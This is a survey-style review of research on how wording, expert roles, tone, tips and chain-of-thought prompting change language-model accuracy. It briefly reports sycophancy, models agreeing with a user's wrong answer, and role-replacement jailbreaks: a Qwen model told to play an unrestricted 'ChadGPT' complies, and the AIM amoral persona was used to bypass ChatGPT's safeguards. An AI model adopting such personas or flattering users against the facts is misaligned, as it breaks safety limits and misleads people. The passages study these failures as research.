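Average accuracy across all wordings does not fall just because researchers add more wordings, so it is a better measure of how much wording matters overall. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured it for 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Like Thakur and colleagues, they reworded the questions themselves, but more conservatively. People checked about 1,250 of the pairs of questions and agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs asked exactly the same thing.

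Average accuracy on the rewordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away. All 13 models lost accuracy on GSM8K, with GPT-4.1 falling from 94.0% to 89.7%. The rewordings may be slightly harder, or the models may have seen the original problems in training.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. For 15% of the GSM8K problems, GPT-4.1 was right on some versions and wrong on others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority vote over their rewordings. Yet the result changed between right and wrong for 23% of the questions, with the gains cancelling the losses.

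Verdicts on individual questions also changed between templates in Hua and colleagues' experiment, despite its stable averages. People judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time. The share was 86% for ARC-Challenge and 52% for GPQA Diamond. It was highest, at 88%, for the factual questions of SimpleQA. GPT-4.1-mini supplied those answers, and Faghih and colleagues found that it gets only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right, so most of the questions with consistent verdicts were probably answered wrongly every time.

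Hua and colleagues can be right that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring, even though wording changes many individual answers. Someone comparing two models' averages over thousands of questions can mostly ignore changes that cancel out. But a customer of Harbour Cycles asks one question in one wording, and if the assistant gets it wrong, a correct answer to someone else doesn't help her.

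Some of the changed answers would have changed without any rewording. Both Thakur and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding to exclude randomness, but this doesn't always make results repeatable. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated some of their greedy runs with the same prompts, up to 7% of answers changed in three multiple-choice runs, and 49% changed in a run of numerical questions about tables. The effect on comparisons between models was small, however.

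*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) directly compares the effect of rewording with run-to-run noise, in models that score a robot's progress from images. The standard deviation was 0.09 when the same instruction was repeated and 0.52 across paraphrases. Repeating the original prompt as many times as the reworded ones would show whether rewording also outweighs noise in question answering.

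### Tests on more recent models

Tests on models released since mid-2025 suggest that the instructions around a question now matter less for strong models, although there are exceptions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another added an expert persona and a reasoning procedure, and a third asked for only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% on these prompts, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this close to 100% left little room for a prompt to help, but a bad prompt could still have lowered them.

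Rewriting the content of a problem affected GPT-5 more than reordering it did. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points in a test of reasoning about which objects are in front of or behind others. Rewriting the statements as well lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. Adding irrelevant statements barely changed GPT-5-mini's overall score, but 14.8% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

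*CombEval* (2026) found a similar but milder pattern in counting problems. All the models scored about the same on the original and rewritten versions. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower when they had to get both versions of a problem right, while the strongest models tested were steadier. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) also reports that reasoning models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt, on questions about what characters in a story believe. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen3 models answered more consistently when they were larger or had long chains of thought switched on, but neither removed the inconsistency.

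A capable model can fail because of a prompt's format. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with a standard few-shot prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions, although that was correct for only about half. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered "yes" to 45.5% and got 92.9% right.

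None of these models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, and most of the experiments used only a few wordings. The experiments are reasonable evidence that sensitivity to instructions has declined, but weak evidence about how the newest models respond when someone rewrites a problem.

### Reading benchmark scores and rankings

A benchmark score belongs to a combination of model, prompt and scoring method. If one model leads another by two points with one prompt, the lead may disappear with a different prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure this directly. Let D(w) be the accuracy of model a minus that of model b under wording w. The wording spread of the pair is then

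S = max D(w) − min D(w), over all the wordings tested.

If a new wording lowers both models' scores by the same amount, S is zero and their ranking stays the same. If it raises one model's score by 3 points and lowers the other's by 3, S is 6, and the second model would lose any lead of less than 6 points that it had under the first wording.

Sensitivity to wording doesn't always make model rankings unreliable. Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy on the original questions closely tracked average accuracy on rewordings, so it still separated strong models from weak ones. Models with similar scores are harder to rank. Su and colleagues state that changing the separator can put any model in the lead, but in their MMLU results only two of the three smaller models ever led when all three received the same separator. Qwen2.5-7B led with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma-2-9B with the other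 five. A dishonest evaluator could put the third model, Llama-3.1-8B, first only by giving the models different separators.

Tools can make comparisons less stable even when they make models more accurate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski let models call a program that answers questions about molecules. The wording of a question affected whether some models called the program, but not what the program reported. Qwen3-8B, asked to count a molecule's heavy atoms, called the program under four of the five wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. The median wording spread for pairs of models was 17 points when they had to call the program and 2 points when the prompt already contained its report. The researchers did not detect this increase in spread with another tool description or the models' own tool-calling format,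 so an evaluator has to record the harness as well as the prompt.

For an ordinary comparison, the most useful report gives the average accuracy over several prompts, the range, and the number of prompts. A worst-case score is nearly meaningless without the number of prompts tested. Evaluators should also distinguish wrong answers from answers that the scoring software could not read. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) does this by measuring accuracy and the share of readable outputs separately. When a single wrong answer has serious consequences, the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording deserves more weight.

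### Attempts to reduce sensitivity

Sometimes a clearer prompt is enough to raise the score. When Su and colleagues added a line stating which character separated the exemplars, Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 52.2% to 77.8%.

Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a question several times before answering it. They report an improvement for six of seven models on SimpleQA, but the paraphrasing mostly made the models answer more often. GPT-3.5 went from answering 9.2% of questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly to 12.3% correctly and 68.2% incorrectly.

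Training could in principle remove this sensitivity for every prompt at once, and the simplest method is to train on many phrasings of each task. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on text with random separators and concluded that this did not help. But their comparison left little room for improvement, because the model's MMLU scores varied by only about one point between separators after ordinary fine-tuning. After training on random separators, they varied by about two points.

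Sadrieh looked at why training on several phrasings might fail to make a model consistent. In training, each phrasing of an example produces a gradient, which sets how much to raise or lower each weight. In a small Llama model, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, so averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest changes, finds the majority direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random instead.

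These methods roughly halved the variance of scores across phrasings of the same example on two models with about 1 billion weights or fewer. Accuracy fell in one of the models and rose in the other. The methods had no such advantage on two models with 8 billion weights, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Sadrieh attributes the difference to LoRA, but the larger models' scores also varied less to begin with, and the experiment did not vary size and training technique separately.

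The gap between the best and worst template for a whole dataset did not shrink in the same way. On average, 54% of the variation arose because templates suited some examples and not others. No single template was best for every example, which limits what a search for the perfect prompt can achieve.

Other methods add a penalty during training when a model responds differently to two phrasings. In Sadrieh's tests, these methods did not reliably reduce the variance, and their benefits did not carry over well from the training tasks to new ones. Shuffling all the phrasings together gave the best accuracy on three of the four models but did little for consistency. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Sadrieh examined six difficult examples by hand, and Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template in four of them, but one of those four answers was incorrect.

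## Roles, tone, rewards and added context

People often add details to a prompt that don't describe the task or how to solve it. They tell the model that it is a physicist, say please, promise it a tip, or mention that they are having a bad day. Unlike rewording, these additions change what the prompt means. They might help through task inference, because in the text that models train on, a physicist's answer to a physics question is probably better than a random person's. Early experiments reported large gains from several of these additions, but larger experiments have mostly found average effects on accuracy close to zero. The effects on individual questions can still be large in either direction.

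### Expert roles and accuracy

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reported some of the large early gains, using a version of GPT-3.5. The researchers told the model that it was an excellent math teacher, sampled several replies, and chose one in which it accepted the role. They then placed this exchange before every question. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task of joining the last letters of several words.

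The paper's explanation is that the role made the model write out its steps. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 did not write out steps when given a plain question, and an instruction to think step by step also raised its score, to 53.2%. On GSM8K, where the model already wrote steps, the role added only 2.2 points. The role text for the last-letter task also described the task, so some of the gain there may have come from a clearer question.

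Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested plain role statements on a much larger scale in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They gave open models from four families 2,410 MMLU questions with 162 roles, from mother to software engineer. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with having no role, and a few lowered it. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than others.

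Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, but some of that gain must be luck, as with the best-case scores for rewordings. A useful method would have to pick the role in advance, and the methods they tried often did no better than choosing at random.

Roles lowered accuracy in a later experiment. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports an MMLU score of 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small Mistral model was asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. When told it was a math expert, it added 3 and 6 and began counting nine outcomes. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role triggers instruction-following behavior that interferes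 with recalling facts. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

In two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, every role raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject. Expert roles did no better than random ones, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the expertise it described.

The most favorable recent evidence comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined expert roles with step-by-step instructions in 20 models and report improvements of up to 44 points. Gemma 3 12B gained that much on AQuA, scoring 20.9% with a plain prompt, 23.2% with a step-by-step instruction and 67.3% with a role added. Random guessing would give 20%, but the model solved 86% of GSM8K problems without a role, so it was probably not guessing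 at algebra. More likely, the software misread the model's answers or the model presented them in an unexpected form, and the role prompt happened to fix this.

Other results in the same experiment went the opposite way. Phi-4's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 73.2% with a plain prompt to 40.0% with a role. On the GSM8K math problems, four of the five OpenAI models scored slightly lower with a mathematician role than with the better of the two ordinary prompts, and the fifth gained 0.3 points. The evidence gives little reason to expect an expert role to make a model's facts or arithmetic more reliable.

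### What roles do to style

A role changes how an answer reads. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, law and technology. In one condition, software shortlisted suitable roles from a collection of 38, and a second model picked one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

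| Quality | No role | Selected expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.550 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.809 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.390 | 4.382 |

With a role, the answers were longer and contained more caveats and technical terms, which the judge rated as deeper but less clear. The average score obscures this trade-off. The role scored slightly higher on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain. The plain prompt scored higher on requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, by 4.435 to 4.319. The only judge was a language model, which may have mistaken technical vocabulary for expertise, so the gain in depth is less certain than the change in style.

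Hu and colleagues saw a similar split. When they asked a Qwen model for an email requesting feedback on a financial report, giving it a writing role led it to add a subject line and a list of specific questions, and the email's score from a judge rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. Roles also raised average scores for extracting information from a text, but lowered them for coding. Someone who wants a certain tone or layout has good reason to specify a role, although describing the tone directly might work as well.

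### Politeness, rudeness and threats

A small experiment suggested that rude prompts can improve accuracy. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote each of 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. It got 84.8% right when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a difference of two questions out of 50.

The same researchers ran the test again in February 2026, averaging over ten runs. In Dobariya and Kumar (2026), a second paper called *Mind Your Tone*, GPT-4o scored 82.6% on very rude prompts and 82.2% on very polite ones, so the gap had almost disappeared. They then moved to 570 MMLU questions and added two more extreme tones, flattery and threats. One of the threats was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The average accuracies, in percent, included these:

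| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

GPT-5-nano scored 11 points lower when threatened, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had its best score with threats. The original 50 questions could not have revealed GPT-5-nano's drop, because it got more than 99% of them right in every tone. Scores varied most across tones for the two smallest models. Tone may not be the only cause of these differences. The flattering text was much longer than the polite text, and the software looked only for an answer letter, so it would presumably have marked a reply to a threat as wrong if the reply contained no letter.

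In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used fewer tones but about 1,450 questions from six subjects. Very rude prompts significantly lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was hardly affected. When they pooled the subjects, most differences were no longer significant. Politeness might still affect the quality of longer answers. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) rated 22,500 responses in three languages for qualities such as clarity and depth, and found that the effect of politeness depended on both the model and the language.

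### Average effects and single questions

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gives the clearest demonstration that a small average effect can hide large ones. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, beginning each question with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times in each form, which let the researchers separate an effect of the wording from the variation between runs.

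GPT-4o answered the same share of questions correctly all 100 times whether it was asked politely or ordered. On questions answered correctly in most runs, GPT-4o scored 4 points higher when ordered, which was not a significant difference, and GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher when asked politely, which was significant. Removing a line that told the model how to format its answer affected reliability more, lowering the share of questions it always got right by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini.

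Politeness sometimes made a large difference on single questions. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one of the two wordings, and another question 63 points more often with the other wording. Accuracy shifted by more than 20 points on at least 20 of the 198 questions, about as many in one direction as in the other. Gaps this large across 100 runs are very unlikely to be run-to-run noise, but nobody has explained why the wording affected these particular questions as it did.

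This may be why people keep recommending such tricks. Someone who adds "please" to a question the model got wrong, and then gets the right answer, has seen a real change and may even be able to repeat it. But on the next question, adding "please" is about as likely to hurt as to help.

### Tips and emotional appeals

At the end of 2023, a social media post claimed that offering a model a tip improves its answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) tested this on 11 tasks, mostly text classification. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 78.0% right when the prompt said there would be no tip, and between 78.1% and 78.3% when it offered $1, $10, $100 or $1,000.

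The Llama 2 models, also long superseded, reacted more strongly but not in a consistent direction. The smallest scored 41.8% with no mention of a tip, 35.3% when the prompt said there would be no tip and 52.6% when it offered $10. The largest fell from 65.0% with no mention of a tip to 56.9% when offered $1,000. The sentence about the tip seems to have acted as another arbitrary change to the input rather than as an incentive.

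Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, retested whether promising pay changes accuracy, using 23 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used eight tasks that economists use to measure people's effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Average accuracy was 68.6% when models were promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when they were told there was no pay. The difference was not significant. With 3,680 answers in each condition, the experiment could have missed an effect of about one percentage point, but not a large one.

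Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model does the same computation whatever the prompt says about pay. This can't be quite right for reasoning models, because a prompt can influence the length of their chain of thought, and a longer chain takes more computation. The experiment shows only that a promise of money didn't produce better answers.

*Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) added emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts and reported relative improvements of 8% on one benchmark and 115% on BIG-Bench. A relative improvement of 115% could mean a rise from 10% to 21.5%.

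Zhao, Yang and colleagues reported a much smaller average effect in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026). They put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks, and most scores for the three models they tested stayed close to those without the sentence. The effects varied more on questions about social situations, where the user's feelings could plausibly bear on the answer. Saying "extremely angry" instead of "angry" made little further difference. They also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using one emotion throughout. Some of the effect on single questions may therefore be predictable, though learning to predict it required running the model on a whole training set with all six emotions.

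### Distractions, position and the user's opinion

The emotional sentences also show how models handle irrelevant text in math problems. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences that did not change the numbers or facts in GSM8K problems, and accuracy barely changed. These sentences are a mild distraction because nothing in an angry remark looks like part of the problem. If the question about Ana's pens also mentioned that her brother has 6 pencils, the model could wrongly use that number. The irrelevant statements that changed many of GPT-5-mini's answers in the spatial reasoning test described earlier were closer to the pencil example.

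The position of text in a prompt can also matter. In most language models, each token's hidden state can draw only on the tokens before it. A role can therefore affect how the model processes a question only if it comes before the question, though a role placed afterward can still affect the answer. Khan and colleagues tried placing the role before the question, after it, and split around it, and recommend putting it first. In long prompts, however, earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions near the end than near the start, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Anthropic's developers responded by repeating some instructions, but say newer models no longer need the repetition. The article gives no measurements for either claim.

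A user's stated opinion is more troublesome because it suggests an answer. Suppose a customer of Harbour Cycles ends her question with "I make it 75 euros." The price list still gives 90, and her remark adds no information about prices. But a model trained on people's preferences may have learned to agree with users, since people tend to like agreement. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. They can measure it by asking the same question with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with a wrong one. A sycophantic model looks more accurate than it is when users are right and less accurate when they are wrong, so averaging the two cases can hide the problem.

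The user's mood seems to have little effect on accuracy. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) added joyful, encouraging, insecure or angry sentences to questions from SycophancyEval, a test set for sycophancy. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2%. Angry sentences written by people lowered it by 0.1%, which the paper suggests could be a sign of sycophancy, but a change that small is more likely to be noise. These results do not apply directly to the customer who says 75 euros, because an angry sentence does not propose an answer.

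### A model's character over a conversation

Developers use system prompts to give a chatbot a name, a manner and a set of limits. Users experience the result as a character that lasts through the conversation, because the harness resends the system prompt and the conversation history to the model at each turn. Earlier replies that are in character are further evidence of how the next one should read, much as Bigelow and colleagues' exemplars pushed Llama towards a personality. By the same reasoning, one slip out of character makes another more likely. The character disappears if the harness starts a new chat without the system prompt.

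A user can also try to replace the character. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a user told a Qwen model to play "ChadGPT", a chatbot with no restrictions, and the model complied. After the researchers gave it the role of a safety monitor, it refused. Across a benchmark of such attempts, a detailed version of this role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, a large effect for a few sentences of text, though nearly three in ten attempts still were not refused.

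Training limits which roles a prompt can make a model play. Salinas and Morstatter asked ChatGPT to answer as AIM, an amoral adviser persona that people were then using to get around its safeguards. The tasks were harmless, such as judging film reviews, but ChatGPT gave no valid answer to around 90% of the questions, mostly because it refused. Its accuracy fell from 78.6% to 6.3%. OpenAI had probably trained the model to reject that role.

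Hu and colleagues also found that the models most heavily trained to follow system prompts changed the most when given a role, for better and for worse. These experiments used single requests or short exchanges, so they are weak evidence about whether a model would maintain a role over hundreds of messages.

### Shorter system prompts for newer models

If a model needs less guidance, some of its system prompt may become a distraction. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, in which Claude reads, edits and runs a user's code. In July 2026, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team wrote in an Anthropic article that the team had removed over 80% of the assistant's system prompt for the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The team found no measurable drop in performance on its coding tests.

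An old instruction told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. This prevented the poor comments that earlier models wrote, but it was wrong for complicated code and for users who wanted comments. The new version tells Claude to match the style and amount of commenting in the surrounding code. When the team read records of its own use of Claude Code, it found single requests that contained contradictory instructions about documentation from the system prompt, the user and other files. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason more to resolve the conflict.

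Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu gave more detail in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview that the programmer Simon Willison published the same month. Willison (2026) notes that lists of things not to do can lower the quality of the newest models' work. Shihipar said that Claude reacts very strongly to prohibitions, which causes confusion if a user later asks for the prohibited thing. Wu advised looking for exceptions to every instruction, because a rule that is right 90% of the time still reaches the model in the other 10% of cases. The team also removed examples after finding that Claude's own ideas were more varied than the examples.

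The change had begun earlier. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared two versions of the prompt and found that "You MUST answer concisely with fewer than 4 lines" had become "A concise response is generally less than 4 lines". OpenAI now gives similar advice. Its guidance for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of internal coding-agent tests and cut token use by 41% to 66%.

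Neither company has published an experiment that isolates the effect of prohibitions. Anthropic's team cut rules, examples and repetition together and measured no loss, so the claim that prohibitions do harm rests on its members' experience. The team also moved some of the text instead of deleting it. For example, instructions on checking and reviewing code are now in separate files that Claude can open when it needs them. Only the most capable models get the shorter prompt. Wu said that older ones still receive the full version because they lack the judgment to do without it.

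## Chain-of-thought prompting and its first experiments

In 2022, prompting models to write out their working made a large difference to their accuracy, unlike assigning them roles or promising them tips. It more than tripled some scores on math word problems. Those models have long been superseded, but today's reasoning models grew out of these experiments.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) anticipated the idea in *Show Your Work*. They trained models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" for tasks such as long addition. They also found that, without this training, four worked examples in a prompt raised a large model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%.

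### Adding reasoning to the exemplars

An ordinary exemplar consists of a question and its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put written reasoning between the two, so that each exemplar became a triple of question, reasoning and answer. Their best-known illustration, slightly shortened, compares the two kinds of prompt:

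| | Ordinary few-shot prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | The same |
| Exemplar answer | 11 | 2 cans of 3 balls is 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6. How many does it have? | The same |
| Model's output | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

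The model can't simply copy the exemplar's steps, because the apple question needs a subtraction and the tennis-ball question does not.

For the experiments, the researchers wrote eight exemplars by hand, without trying out different versions, and used the same eight for four of their five sets of math problems. The fifth set, AQuA, is multiple choice and needed its own exemplars. They tested five families of models (GPT-3, Codex, LaMDA, PaLM and UL2) on these problems, and tested most of the families on commonsense questions and on symbolic puzzles such as joining the last letters of the words in a name. The baseline was an ordinary few-shot prompt. These were the results on GSM8K for the largest model in each family, in percent:

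| Model | Answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion weights | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex, size not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on GSM8K's training problems and paired with a second model that selected good solutions. PaLM narrowly beat this with eight exemplars, although it had three times as many weights.

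The gain depended heavily on how many steps a problem needed. On problems with a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. Results on commonsense questions were mixed. PaLM rose from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, but only from 78.1% to 79.9% on CommonsenseQA. GPT-3's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 79.5% to 73.5%.

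In the last-letter puzzle, the exemplars used two-word names. When they included reasoning, PaLM solved almost all new two-word names, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, while the ordinary prompt failed on the longer ones. The model was therefore extending the procedure to names longer than those in the exemplars, though less accurately as length increased. Wei and colleagues call this a toy task because the exemplars already contain the whole method.

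### The 100-billion-weight threshold

Wei and colleagues concluded that CoT prompting helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. It often made smaller models less accurate. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 4.0% to 2.4% for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, and from 3.2% to 1.6% for a LaMDA model with 8 billion. Small models produced fluent but illogical chains of thought, and their output was often repetitive or never reached a final answer.

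The researchers' own results suggest a less definite boundary. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 9.6% to 29.9% at 62 billion weights, well below the supposed threshold. To see what additional size contributed, the researchers read 45 of this model's errors. In 20 it had misunderstood the question, and in 18 it had left out a step. One problem asked how many 6-inch pieces someone could cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest PaLM converted 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8.

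The threshold does not hold for current small models. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment, Qwen3-8B solved 95% of GSM8K problems with its thinking mode off. The main reason is probably training, since developers now often train small models on chains of thought written by larger ones, a technique called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that small models trained this way reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

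Pretraining has also changed. DeepSeek found that the web pages used to train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, along with a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had seen a great deal of written reasoning before anyone prompted it. The 2022 result is best understood as describing models trained like the ones tested then. Wei and colleagues warned that a model's size is hard to separate from the amount of computation used to train it.

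### Testing what the steps contribute

A chain of thought does several things at once. It states an equation, gives the model more tokens to compute with, and may bring relevant knowledge into play. Wei and colleagues changed the exemplars to test each of these separately. For LaMDA with 137 billion weights, they report these scores on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier problems:

| Content of the exemplars | GSM8K | MAWPS |
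|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |

On GSM8K, prompting with the equation alone (second row) scored lower than both standard prompting (first row) and full chain-of-thought prompting (last row), so on these problems the words must help the model find the right calculation. On MAWPS, whose equations are easier to read off from the question, the equation alone produced about half of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

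In one of the paper's examples, Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA wrote out a full chain of thought, it worked out that he scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total. When it wrote only an equation, it gave 4 + 20 × 0.25, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. The expression happens to equal 9 too, but the model evaluated it as 6.

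The dots were a test of whether extra computation alone improves answers. A model that writes dots before its answer runs its calculation more times, as it does when it writes words, but the dots carry no intermediate results. They did not help, which suggests that the content of the steps matters. The test is not conclusive, because the model wrote only one dot for each character of the equation, often fewer tokens than a full chain would take, and nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots.

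Putting the reasoning after the answer tests whether the exemplars help only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. The prompt still contains the same reasoning, but the model writes its own steps too late to affect its answer. The gain disappeared on GSM8K, and accuracy on the last-letter puzzle fell to zero, compared with 77.5% when the steps came first. This is the most informative of the three tests because it changes only the order of the text.

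LaMDA was a weak model, so the GSM8K scores being compared differ by about eight percentage points. But across five different exemplar orders, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

### Other writers' exemplars

One person wrote the reasoning in the original exemplars, with which LaMDA scored 14.3% on GSM8K. When two other members of the team wrote their own reasoning for the same questions, it scored 15.5% and 17.6%. It scored 11.1% with a deliberately terse version, and between 12.6% and 12.7% with three sets of exemplars taken from GSM8K's training problems, with solutions by crowd workers. All these scores were well above the 6.5% it achieved with the ordinary prompt, so the method does not depend on one writer's style.

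The choice of writer mattered more on other tasks. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one writer's exemplars and 71.4% with another's on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two members could not write exemplars that worked, but the model solved the task perfectly with a third member's exemplars.

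### Reading the chains

The researchers also read 100 of LaMDA's chains on GSM8K, 50 that led to correct answers and 50 that led to wrong ones. Nearly all of the first 50 were sound. The main text lists two that reached the correct answer by coincidence, while the appendix lists one. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculated that each group has 12 penguins, then gave 12 as the number left without subtracting.

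Of the 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 27 had major errors of understanding or coherence. The other 23 were nearly right:

- 4 contained only a slip in arithmetic.
- 8 put a wrong number into an otherwise correct solution.
- 11 left out one step.

The model also made arithmetic errors alongside other mistakes, but giving it a calculator raised its score only from 14.3% to 17.8%. Most of its failures came from choosing the wrong steps.

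The sound chains come from the minority of problems that LaMDA could solve, presumably the easier ones. A model is also unlikely to reach the right number on a word problem by accident. Wei and colleagues expect faulty reasoning behind correct answers to be more common on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A sound chain also does not prove that the model relied on it.

### "Let's think step by step"

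Writing exemplars for each new task takes effort. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced them with one sentence. Their method, zero-shot CoT, uses the model twice:

1. The software places "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model continues with its reasoning.
2. The software sends back the question, that sentence and the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the phrase, and the software takes the first number it produces.

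The second step is needed because, with no exemplar to copy, the model may end its reasoning in any form. For text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, the scores in percent were:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight exemplars with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
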